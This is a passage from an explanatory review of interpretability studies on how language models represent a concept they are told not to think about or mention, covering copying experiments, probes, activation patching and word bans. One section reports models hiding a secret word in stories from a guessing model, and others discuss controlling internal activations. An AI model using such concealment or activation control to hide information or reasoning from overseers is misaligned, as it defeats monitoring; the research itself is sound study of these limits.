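The average under the ban is about 30 times the average with no mention, but only about a forty-fifth of the average under "think". The ban's effect appears in brief spikes at single tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern, responding under "think" and almost never under "don't think". However, the researcher had checked only a few of these features by hand and gave no overall figures.

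Under the "think" instruction, the concept's activity peaked at words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept could plausibly have followed. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", for instance, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". This supports Lindsey's idea that thinking about a word on request uses some of the same mechanisms as saying it.

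Another team ran the experiment on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. All the models represented the concept more strongly than baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it at close to baseline, though often slightly above. Larger models showed no clear advantage. The team argues that if a model with fewer than a billion parameters can do this, the explanation is probably something simple like attention tags rather than awareness of its own thoughts. That seems reasonable, although the team didn't test the tags directly either.

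The same replication casts some doubt on Lindsey's explanation for the drop in the final layers. If confidence about the next word drowns out the concept, the concept should fade at around the layer where that confidence forms. Confidence typically formed first, but across words the two timings were only weakly related, and in most models the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Activity that lasted to the final layer also did little visible harm, as the Qwen and Gemma models still gave a high probability to the correct sentence.

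The largest comparison, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, tested 25 open models. A positive suppression score means that the ban pushed a concept such as bread below its level in a comparison prompt with no instruction. Almost every model scored near zero. The concept had little activity to remove, because the comparison prompt didn't mention bread and the sentence to be copied was about something else. A score of zero therefore means that the model cancelled most of the effect of reading the word "bread" in the ban, at least at the layer where the benchmark measured it.

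The models were much better at strengthening a concept's representation than at suppressing it. Most could strengthen it by different amounts when told to think about the concept "at intensity k out of 4", and many could restrict it to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence. None could confine it to a particular layer when asked. Across training checkpoints of Olmo, an open model family, the overall control score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 to about 0.38 during the first stage of training, then levelled off. Like the base model's results in the Golden Gate Bridge test, this suggests that models learn to respond to such instructions mostly by predicting text.

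Neurofeedback experiments give much weaker evidence of control. In these experiments, the prompt contains examples with scores computed from the model's own activations, and the model has to learn from them how to raise or lower the score. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports small but statistically significant effects in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed. Models may therefore have little general ability to adjust their activations, and depend instead on written instructions that they were trained to follow.

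### Why the results differ

Anthropic's researchers found that a forbidden concept stays active, and sometimes that it surfaces in nearly every trial. The studies of open models found almost nothing left. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How it measures the concept | Main comparison | Result under "don't think" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Nine Claude models | Cosine with a concept vector | Unrelated concepts | Above baseline in most models |
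| Gurnee and colleagues, wordings | Claude models of three sizes | Top J-lens word at any layer or token | A mere mention | About as frequent as after a mention |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 40 concepts | A finished Claude model and its base model | Top five J-lens words at any token | "Think about X" | Present in nearly every trial |
| Gemma replication | Gemma 3 27B | Cosine, features and decoded descriptions | No mention | Barely above baseline |
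| 14-model replication | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 | Average cosine | Unrelated concepts | Near baseline, often slightly above |
| *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* | 25 open models | Average strength along a concept vector | No instruction | About the same as no instruction |

The measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Gurnee and colleagues count a trial as positive if the concept surfaces anywhere, which gives it many chances. In the 40-concept test they read about 14 layers, and a sentence like the one about the painting has about ten tokens, so each trial involves roughly 140 readings. Suppose the concept has a 2% chance of appearing in each reading, and suppose for simplicity that the readings are independent. The chance that it appears at least once is

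1 − 0.98^140 ≈ 0.94

Averaging the same readings would give 2% and lead a researcher to report that the concept had almost vanished, while counting the trials in which it surfaced would give 94%.

Counting trials in this way also hides differences between instructions. If "think" raised the chance per reading from 2% to 50%, the share of positive trials could rise only from 94% to 100%, even though the concept would appear 25 times as often. This may be why "think" and "don't think" look so similar in the 40-concept test and so different in Gemma. The rate per reading in that test isn't known, so the example shows only that the two sets of results are compatible. But the large number of readings alone doesn't explain the concept's appearances, because in the main experiment, which also searched every layer and token, a concept almost never reached the top of the lens without an instruction.

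The instruments also respond to different parts of an activation. The J-lens picks out the small part of a concept's representation that the model uses to name the concept, and most of a concept vector lies outside that part. Gurnee and colleagues found that instructions affect the two parts very differently. When they showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python, the word "python" became much stronger in the J-lens, but the reading from a probe for Python code, with its J-lens part removed, hardly changed. The probe did respond to real Python code. They found the same pattern with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. An instruction can therefore change the label a model is ready to use without changing its underlying representation of what it is reading, and an average over the whole concept vector could miss much of that change.

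Wording can't explain why Lindsey's results differ from the replications, because the replications copied Lindsey's prompts. It could explain part of the contrast with Gurnee and colleagues' results, since their outright bans are more emphatic. But the 14-model team also tried three of Gurnee and colleagues' wordings, including "X is irrelevant to this task", and found that the models showed no more control than with the original prompts. The team measured cosines, so the advantage of "ignore" may exist only in the J-lens, or only in Claude.

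The baseline also matters. Lindsey's charts compare the concept with zero or with unrelated concepts. If the bread vector has a cosine of 0.02 with a sentence even when nobody has mentioned bread, comparing with zero makes that 0.02 look like a trace left by the ban. The replication on Gemma avoids this by comparing each sentence with itself, with and without the word in the prompt. But the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the Claude and Gemma results. In Claude, the concept stood out from the range of unrelated concepts even under "don't think", whereas in Gemma that range was so wide that even the effect of "think" fell within it.

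The remaining explanations concern the models themselves. Claude may keep more of a forbidden concept active than Gemma does, or its activations may just be easier to measure, as the researcher who tested Gemma suspects. The typical size of the cosine between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would halve the background noise and make the same faint signal easier to see. Anthropic doesn't publish the dimensions of its models, and outsiders can't record Claude's activations to check.

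The finding that open models return to baseline depends partly on which layer is measured. The benchmark takes each model's suppression score from the layer where suppression works best. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), the paper version of the benchmark, reports that in later layers the concept remains above baseline under "don't think", which is closer to the result for Claude. Overall, a ban probably removes most of the activity that an instruction to think about the concept would produce, but leaves a small, uneven remainder that some measures detect and others average out.

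### Is copying too easy?

Copying a sentence is easy for a language model, which might make a side thought easier to control than usual. One version of the benchmark tested this by replacing the copying with algebra, where the model had to differentiate a polynomial and factor the result. As the problems got harder, the models got more of them wrong, but their internal representation of the concept they had been told to think about stayed elevated. Thinking about the concept didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy.

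Gurnee and colleagues did find that two silent tasks could interfere with each other to some extent. They asked a model to hold citrus fruits in mind and work out a sum while copying a sentence. The fruits and the answer almost never appeared in the lens at the same token, and the answer reached the lens's top five in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only side task. Two unrelated concepts, such as fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A demanding calculation might therefore displace a forbidden concept at some tokens, regardless of the instruction to avoid it. The experiment didn't include such an instruction, so this is untested.

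Copying is also unusual because the forbidden concept is normally unrelated to the sentence. The Gemma replication accidentally included a few exceptions. In the four "don't think" trials that Gemma failed, the sentence it had to copy involved the forbidden concept, either by name or, when the concept was plastic, through a mention of bubble wrap. When told not to think about bread while writing "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", Gemma wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". It treated the instruction as a ban on writing the word, though the prompt included no such ban, and it must have used some information about bread and ovens to find the replacements.

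## What happens inside when a model is told not to mention something?

In the copying experiments, the banned concept usually had nothing to do with the sentence, so the model could copy it without using the concept. Many real bans are harder to follow. A model describing a kitchen without mentioning knives will keep reaching places where a knife would fit. Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati of Yale University studied bans of this kind in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, from May 2026. They report that banned concepts remain "highly recoverable" from a model's activations and shift its answers slightly towards them, even when the forbidden words never appear. Their probes measure a concept's temporary presence in the activations, and their comparison of the answers tests whether the ban affects what the model writes. Neither method measures the knowledge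 stored in the weights.

### Arctic scenes without white bears

The experiment covers 17 concepts, among them white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 contexts, which are short requests that tend to bring one of the concepts to mind. Each context comes in five versions:

| Condition | What follows "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing |
| Mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
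| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirect ban | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. For each concept and layer, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a linear probe to distinguish examples with the concept, such as "A polar bear stood near the ice shelf", from similar ones without it, such as "The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline". Some of the negative examples were deliberately close, like "A large animal moved through the snow". The probes were right about 80% of the time on examples held back from training.

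The researchers then applied the probes to the five kinds of prompt. If f(h) is the probe's output for an activation h, between 0 and 1, the effect of a ban is

Δ = f(h_ban) − f(h_no mention)

They calculated this from the last token alone, from an average over all the tokens, and from an average over the tokens associated with the concept. These are the scores at the layer where each method gave the largest difference for a direct ban:

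| Tokens used | Layer | No mention | Indirect ban | Direct ban | Mention | Δ for direct ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.278 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Concept's tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.810 |

At the last token, the effect of a ban peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then faded, while the score for a mention stayed high through the middle and later layers. Averaged over all tokens, the ban's effect lasted through nearly the whole network.

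A true white bear effect would mean that forbidding a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does. Ramnauth and Scassellati say they did not consistently find this. The direct ban scores above the mention in all three rows of the table, by 0.30 at the last token and by about 0.03 and 0.01 in the other two rows. But each row shows only the layer where the ban's effect was largest. In the scores for the concept's own tokens, the mention is ahead by 0.02 to 0.07 at every listed layer from 8 upwards. The researchers describe the overall pattern as

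f(mentioned) > f(banned) ≫ f(absent)

The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, which were tested with indirect bans. Averaged over layers, Gemma scored 0.131 with no mention, 0.537 under an indirect ban and 0.708 with a mention. Mistral scored 0.088, 0.459 and 0.550 in the same conditions.

The order is limited as evidence because the "mention" prompt asks the model to write about white bears, which should raise the concept's activity above the level that a passing remark would produce. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether forbidding a concept lowers its activity below that level. The comparison across models is also uneven, because the "mention" prompt names the concept and the indirect ban doesn't. A fairer match for the ban would have been "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions."

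### How much of the signal is the ban itself?

The best evidence on this comes from the layer 0 scores. The researchers count 33 layers in a model that has 32, so layer 0 must be the vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer has run. No context has reached the words "white bear" at that point, so their vectors cannot yet reflect whether the prompt requests or bans them. The probe on the concept's own tokens still scored 0.802 both when the prompt banned the concept and when it requested it, compared with 0.219 when the prompt didn't mention it.

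That is a difference of 0.583, or 72% of the peak, before the model has done any processing. The difference is 0.583 again at layer 28. Later layers could produce this score in some other way, but the simplest explanation is that the probe detects the concept's name in the instruction.

Averaging over all tokens doesn't avoid the problem. In "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear.", five of the nine words belong to the ban. Indirect bans leave out the name but keep related words such as "white", "mammal" and "arctic", and a probe trained on sentences about polar bears may respond to those. In Mistral, the largest effect of an indirect ban, 0.526, came at layer 0, where the probe can read only the separate word vectors.

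A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with that of guesses made without looking inside the model. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained the same Llama model to leave five ingredients out of its recipes, then used a probe to predict which of them each recipe would omit. The probe was right 83.8% of the time, but always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4%. For the banned concepts, the equivalent comparison would be with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, and the layer 0 scores suggest that it would do well.

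The last token is a better place to look, because the model generates the first word of its answer from that position. But at layer 3, an outright request for a white bear scored 0.366, slightly below the 0.389 for a prompt that never mentions one, so the probe can't be a good detector of white bears at that layer.

The wording of the prompts might explain this. The direct ban ends with "white bear", while the request has three more words after it, "in the description". If the last token in an early layer mostly carries information from the words just before it, the probe may be measuring how recently the prompt named the bear. The indirect ban also ends with its description of the animal, and it scored 0.604. Comparing "Mention white bear." with "Do not mention white bear." would remove the difference in position.

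Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the concept becomes active while the model reads the instruction, and that later layers then weaken it as the model prepares an answer that complies. The concept could also fade without any mechanism for suppressing it, because deeper layers predict the next word, which under a ban is unlikely to have much to do with bears. A prompt that mentions white bears in passing would help to separate these explanations, because if the concept faded just as quickly there, the ban would not be the cause. The concept could also persist in a form that the probe doesn't detect, like the AVOID(bread) representation that a reader proposed in the discussion of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*.

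### Attention to the forbidden words

If a ban works by keeping the model alert to a concept, the model might attend more to the concept's name under a ban than under a request. Ramnauth and Scassellati expected this, but in their results the ban reduced attention to the name by about 16% on average. That percentage comes from the paper's table, which gives 0.0119 for the request and a difference of −0.0019, putting the ban at about 0.010. The paper's text instead gives 0.001 for the ban and 0.012 for the request, which would imply a drop of more than 90%, yet it reports a difference of only −0.002. The 0.001 probably has a misplaced decimal point.

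Average attention under a direct ban also didn't differ significantly from attention under a ban on something unrelated (0.0104 against 0.0095, p = .55). This comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt with an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", usually contains no words for white bears for the model to attend to. With so few pairs, the result can't show that the two kinds of ban work alike.

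Some attention heads did behave differently. One head in layer 14 directed 0.068 more of its attention to the concept's name under the ban than under the request, and 0.053 more than under the unrelated ban. The p-value for the second difference was .0057, which is weak evidence in a model with 1,024 heads, since about six would reach that level by chance. The first difference comes from many more prompts and is probably real. But the ban and the request also place the name at different distances from the end of the prompt, which might affect how much attention the name receives. Even a real increase in attention to the forbidden word wouldn't show what the head does with the information.

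### Does the banned concept shape the answer?

For each answer, the researchers checked whether it named the concept and measured how close it was to the concept in meaning:

| Condition | Answers naming the concept | Average similarity | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Mention | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Direct ban | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirect ban | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
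| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

The fall from 48.3% to zero overstates the ban's effect, because the model named the concept in only 10% of answers when nobody had brought it up. The zero may also be misleading, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the concept from their analysis of the bans, and 33 answers are missing from the direct ban's total. If all 33 were excluded for that reason, the model broke the ban about 8% of the time, only slightly below the 10% baseline.

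The evidence that the concept influences the answers comes from the similarity scores. In matched comparisons, answers under a direct ban were 0.012 closer to the concept than answers with no mention (p = .008). The effect size is

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences = 0.23

which is usually considered small. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. The effect was stronger for some concepts, including knives and passwords. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care, which are close to the topic but are also reasonable things to write about in that context.

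Answers written under an unrelated ban, "Do not mention flowers", were closer in meaning to white bears than answers written under "Do not mention white bear" (matched difference 0.0115, p = .001). So the small rise over the no-mention baseline might come from adding any ban at all, perhaps because it changes the length or style of the answer, while the specific ban pushes the answer away from the concept.

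But that comparison isn't fair either, because the researchers removed answers that name the concept from the direct and indirect bans but not from the unrelated ban, where about 12% of answers name it. If those answers have an average similarity above about 0.41, removing them would bring the unrelated ban below the direct one. This is plausible, since the average under the request is 0.395 and only half of the answers in that condition name the concept. Applying the same filter to all five conditions would show whether it happens. For now, we can't tell from these answers whether the banned concept influenced them.

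### Secret words in stories

Other studies give stronger evidence that a forbidden concept can influence an answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for the effect of irrelevant information in a prompt on what a model writes, and measured it in 13 models. This leakage doesn't require a ban, or even a sensible connection between the information and the answer. *Guilt by Association* (2026) used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is..." and found that the koalas influenced the answer about Michael. An experiment on bans therefore has to separate the effect of forbidding a word from the leakage that the word would cause anyway.

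In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word such as "violin", told it "Do not mention this word, reference it, or hint at it in any way", and asked for a short story on any subject. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to choose the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, the prompt said only "Your word is 'violin'", with no instruction to hide it.

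The secret word never appeared in any story, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a "great lens". Without an instruction to hide the word, the guesser was right 97–100% of the time for four of the five main models. The instruction lowered the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still well above chance. For Opus, accuracy was 78% with or without the instruction. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 99% to 42%, so the guesser chose the wrong story more often than the right one.

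A stronger instruction to avoid every theme and image associated with the word made the guesser do worse than chance for six of the seven models tested. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety miles an hour. The instruction affected the plot long before any banned word might have appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ban only removes words at the end. Holtzman and West didn't record activations, but information about the secret must have influenced the model's choices.

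The setting probably exaggerates the effect. The prompt contained almost nothing except the secret and a request for a story, so the model had little else to draw on, and "Your word is 'violin'" could easily be read as an assignment to write about violins. Short jokes showed no leakage, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Among the five main models, only Llama 4 leaked clearly in five-paragraph essays. Sonnet's results are harder to interpret because, under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "bracket" or "copper".

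Model size mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the white bear study, showed no detectable leakage in the stories, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 84%. Ramnauth and Scassellati may therefore have found only a tiny shift because they used a small model.

Leakage also appears with numbers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to protect a number avoid it even in unrelated answers, but don't avoid other numbers in the same prompt. The avoidance therefore comes from the instruction and not just from the number's presence in the prompt.

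The game of Taboo is closer to the kitchen example, because the player has to describe a word without using the words that come most naturally. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and for 91.2% when it did. The paper also tested a filter that made Gemma go back whenever it wrote a forbidden word, which raised the share of valid descriptions to 96.4%. These descriptions were also somewhat easier to guess. The target was among another Gemma's ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of them, compared with 11.3% when Gemma had followed the prompt.

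Candussio and colleagues think the instruction makes the model overcautious, so that it leaves out useful information as well as forbidden words. If so, a prompt does more than filter the output. But the gap is only about 11 cards, so it needs a larger test.

### How this fits with the copying experiments

The white bear study seems to conflict with the copying experiments on open models, where a forbidden concept was barely more active than one that nobody had mentioned. The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because Llama 3.1 8B controlled its activations best of the 25 models in *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, and Ramnauth and Scassellati found banned concepts easy to recover in that same model.

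The choice of tokens probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. The copying experiments measured only the sentence the model wrote, while the high probe scores came largely from the words of the ban. At the last token, where the ban's own words matter less in later layers, the concept faded, which agrees with the copying results. Both kinds of experiment also found that a ban usually leaves a concept less active than a request to think or write about it does.

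They could still differ when the task invites the concept. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* suggests that a model probably can't suppress a concept it needs for its output. Gemma's rewording of the sentence about fresh bread fits this view, since it could hardly have replaced the word without using information about bread. Likewise, a model describing a kitchen may represent knives only briefly, at the points where it has to avoid mentioning them.

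No direct replication of the white bear study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A useful replication would apply the probes only to the answer's tokens, then remove the concept's direction while the model writes. If the model's description of a kitchen began to mention knives, the representation was helping the model comply. If the description stopped mentioning chopping boards instead, the representation was shaping the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their evidence is correlational and leaves this question open.

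Probing a model's activations is not a safe way to predict how changing them will affect its performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. A direction in its activations distinguished names that had already appeared from names that hadn't. Removing that direction made the model perform even worse, although it had seemed an obvious cause of the poor performance.

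## Where in the network does a ban act, and why does it sometimes fail?

A language model told not to say "Paris" and then asked for the capital of France will sometimes answer "Paris" anyway. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared a model's activations when it obeyed such a ban with its activations when it didn't, to find where in the network the ban takes effect. These measurements concern a word's temporary presence in the activations, not the knowledge stored in the weights, and some of them test whether that activity affects the answer.

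Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, on 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word. The prompts ranged from idioms ("Spill the ___") and facts to surreal sentences. To exclude ambiguous prompts, Rana had a second model answer each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only those where its answer matched. One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word. The other added a line such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, or 40,000 in total.

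### Some words are harder to ban than others

Rana's main measure is semantic pressure, the probability that the model would answer with the word if nobody had banned it:

P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(the word ends | v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", with and without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". P₁ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt, so P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowers it.

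Violations became more common as pressure rose, roughly along this curve:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

At P₀ = 0.1 the bracket is −2.67 and the curve gives a rate of about 6%; at P₀ = 0.9 they are −0.47 and about 39%. The observed rates were 5% for prompts with a pressure below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. The match is probably closer than these numbers suggest, because the model rarely gives an answer a middling probability. Most prompts in these two groups should therefore have pressures near 0 or 1, where the curve gives 5% and 45%.

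Pressure predicts averages much better than it predicts single prompts, which vary widely around the curve. Even when the model was almost certain to give an answer, a ban kept that answer out more than half the time. To see what else matters, Rana split the prompts into failures, where the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the forbidden word, and successes, where it didn't. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes, but this isn't an estimate of how often bans fail in everyday use, because Rana had chosen the prompts to cover the whole range of pressures.

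| | Pressure below 0.2 | Pressure 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 942 | 465 |
| Failures | 62 | 438 |
| Average fall in the word's probability, successes | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Average fall in the word's probability, failures | −0.41 | 0.19 |

Some of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition, because a word can't be the likeliest answer unless P₁ is fairly high. Putting the two groups back together avoids this problem. For the high-pressure prompts, the average fall is

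(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56

For the low-pressure prompts, the same calculation gives about −0.01, so in this test banning a word that was already unlikely had almost no effect on average. The ban made the word slightly less likely in most prompts and much more likely in a few.

### The last six layers

Rana tracked the forbidden word through the network with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one. With or without the ban, the word's probability stayed near zero from layer 0 to layer 21 and rose only in layers 22 to 27. Without the ban, its final probability was 0.94 on the high-pressure prompts where the ban would later fail and 0.93 on those where it would succeed, so the lens readings did not distinguish them. With the ban, the final probability was 0.86 for the failures and 0.22 for the successes.

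When the ban worked, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell in the last few layers. The 0.22 figure covers only the word's first token. The probability of the whole word fell further, presumably because the same token can also begin a permitted word.

Because the residual stream is a running total, Rana could split the forbidden word's final score, or logit, into contributions from attention and from the feed-forward networks, the small networks that work on each token separately. These are the contributions at layer 27 for high-pressure prompts under the ban:

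| | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 |

In both the successes and the failures, the feed-forward network raises the forbidden word's score and attention lowers it. In the failures, the feed-forward network raises it more and attention lowers it less. Together these differences add about 3.2 logits to the word's score, which would multiply its odds by e^3.2, or roughly 24, if the scores of all other words stayed the same. The feed-forward network accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the 3.2 logits.

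The feed-forward network processes one token at a time, so it can respond to the ban only through information that attention has already brought to that token. The split therefore doesn't show that the feed-forward network detects the ban. The split also covers only the forbidden word's score. If the feed-forward network raised every word's score equally, the probabilities wouldn't change.

### What activation patching shows

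Rana tested for causal effects on 250 prompts by copying the residual stream from the run without the ban into the run with it. Each copy replaced one layer at the position where the model chooses its answer. Copying any layer up to 17 had almost no effect. On prompts where the ban had worked, copying layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and copying layer 27 raised it by 0.38.

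Copying layer 27 necessarily reproduces the answer from the run without the ban, because only the conversion into word probabilities comes after that layer. The 0.38 is therefore the average difference between the two runs. The result for layer 25 is more informative, because copying it raised the probability by at most 0.07, even though the copied vector came from a run with no ban. The last two layers must have removed at least 0.31 of the possible 0.38, which they could do because attention could still read the ban in the prompt. This is good evidence that in Rana's successes, the last two layers can do most of the suppression by themselves.

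In the failures, copying layers 20 to 27 lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely in those prompts. But Rana drew the 250 prompts evenly from five ranges of pressure, so high-pressure prompts make up only about a fifth of the failures in this test, compared with 70% of all failures. The result therefore mostly describes the less common kind of failure, in which the word was not an obvious answer to begin with.

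### Does naming the word prime it?

A popular explanation for why bans fail is that they put a forbidden word, such as "Paris", into the model's context. On this view, the model attends more to "Paris" than to "Do not", and the ban works as a cue. Rana compared the attention to each just before the model answered, averaged over all layers and attention heads. In 90% of failures, the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not".

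The attention pattern also appeared in 93% of successes. About 2,300 of the 2,500 prompts showed it, and 24% of those failed, compared with 25% of all prompts, so the pattern is almost useless for predicting whether a ban will fail. The first version of Rana's paper didn't report the rate among successes. The revised version does, and concludes that the attention pattern can't be a mechanism of failure.

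An older experiment suggests why models so often attend to the forbidden word when a ban succeeds. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2 chat models to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding the right answer. They divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts and found that 35 of them, 28 attention heads and 7 feed-forward layers, were enough to reproduce the full suppression. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word on average 20% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. These ten also tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to, so in this model attending to the forbidden word is part of how the ban works.

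Rana's averages could easily miss a difference between successes and failures in a small set of heads like these. In Llama-2, the ten heads raise the average attention to the forbidden word across all 1,024 heads only from about 0.86% to 1.04%.

The suppressing heads can also suppress the wrong word. When Wang and colleagues forbade only the word "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they also described the assistant as being "from California", the figure fell to 17.7%. Replacing the outputs of the top three suppressing heads with those from the original prompt raised it to 59.9%, and doing the same for four feed-forward layers as well raised it to 94.3%. The heads had apparently suppressed "California" even though it wasn't banned. The trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no version that worked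 on the 70-billion-parameter one.

When a ban worked, Llama-2 usually gave its next most likely answer. If its most likely answers were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order, forbidding "Football" produced "Tennis". The ban also suppressed close variants of the word, and the model seems to have kept its existing ranking of the remaining answers rather than computing a new one.

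Rana's data partly support the priming idea. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Of the roughly 410 prompts where the probability rose, about 41% failed. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining third it changed the probability little. Most failures look like weak suppression rather than priming.

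Even the gap between 27% and 13% should be interpreted with care. A word with a probability below 0.2 will rarely become the most likely answer unless the ban raises that probability, so low-pressure failures almost have to show priming. The count also includes rises of any size, even though rounding in the model's arithmetic shifted these probabilities by a median of 0.003. The clearest cases are the 62 low-pressure failures, about 6% of the low-pressure prompts, where the average rise was 0.41.

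A ban may fail because of contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour any word that has appeared in its prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and showed that even a random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely when placed before an unrelated question. The probability of such a word was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without the mention, and the mention could multiply it by 10 to 100. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues traced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B to 36 attention heads. Switching those heads off moved the distracting word from about 38th place among the model's candidates to about 1,290th, on average. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models, with a weaker effect in larger ones.

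Entrainment of that size would raise a word's probability to 0.10 at most, so it can't fully explain an average rise of 0.41. Switching off the heads responsible for entrainment in Rana's 62 low-pressure failures would show how much it contributes.

Another result suggests that banning a word leaves a strong trace of it in the model's activations. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computed a direction in the activations from instructions to leave a word out. When the researchers mapped this direction to words, the excluded word scored highly, so adding the direction would have made the model more likely to say it.

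### How far the one-word result extends

In Rana's setting, a ban acts late and mainly affects the choice of word. However, the setting covers only one fairly small model, and the one-word format often leaves no good alternative to the banned word. If a prompt asks for the chemical symbol for gold and forbids "Au", the model can either break the rule or give a wrong answer. Some failures may therefore reflect how Qwen handles conflicting instructions rather than how well it can suppress a word.

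The logit lens is also limited because it can miss a concept the model isn't about to name. The J-lens is better at finding unspoken words in middle layers, so repeating Rana's experiment with it would help show whether obeying a ban changes anything before layer 22.

In other tasks, the important layers are elsewhere. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the correct answer above the wrong one only 45–58% of the time. Yet adding "not" shifted their scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so the negation had an effect even when the answer was wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention layers around layer 14 of 32 were important for producing the correct answer, while attention a few layers later favoured the wrong one. Blocking the final token's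 attention to the rest of the prompt in the later layers raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

This differs from Rana's result, where late attention worked against the forbidden word. The difference may come from the tasks. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, and Zhou and colleagues found the middle layers promoting such alternatives in more than 80% of examples, but found signs of those layers suppressing the negated concept in only a little over 30%. "Do not use the word Paris" doesn't point to an alternative in the same way, so the model may have to rely more on suppression. The preceding text may also matter. *Don't Think of the White Bear* reports that after distracting text, some middle-layer heads amplify a forbidden word while early layers suppress it.

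### Word bans in longer text

Studies of longer answers mostly measure whether models obey and give much less detail about how. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with between one and twelve rules. The models obeyed a ban on a single word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 90% of the time overall, making it one of the most reliably followed of the 36 types of rule.

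That is hard to reconcile with Rana's 44% violation rate unless a longer answer rarely forces the issue. Suppose an essay has three places where the forbidden word is the obvious choice, each with a 44% risk. The chance of getting past all three is

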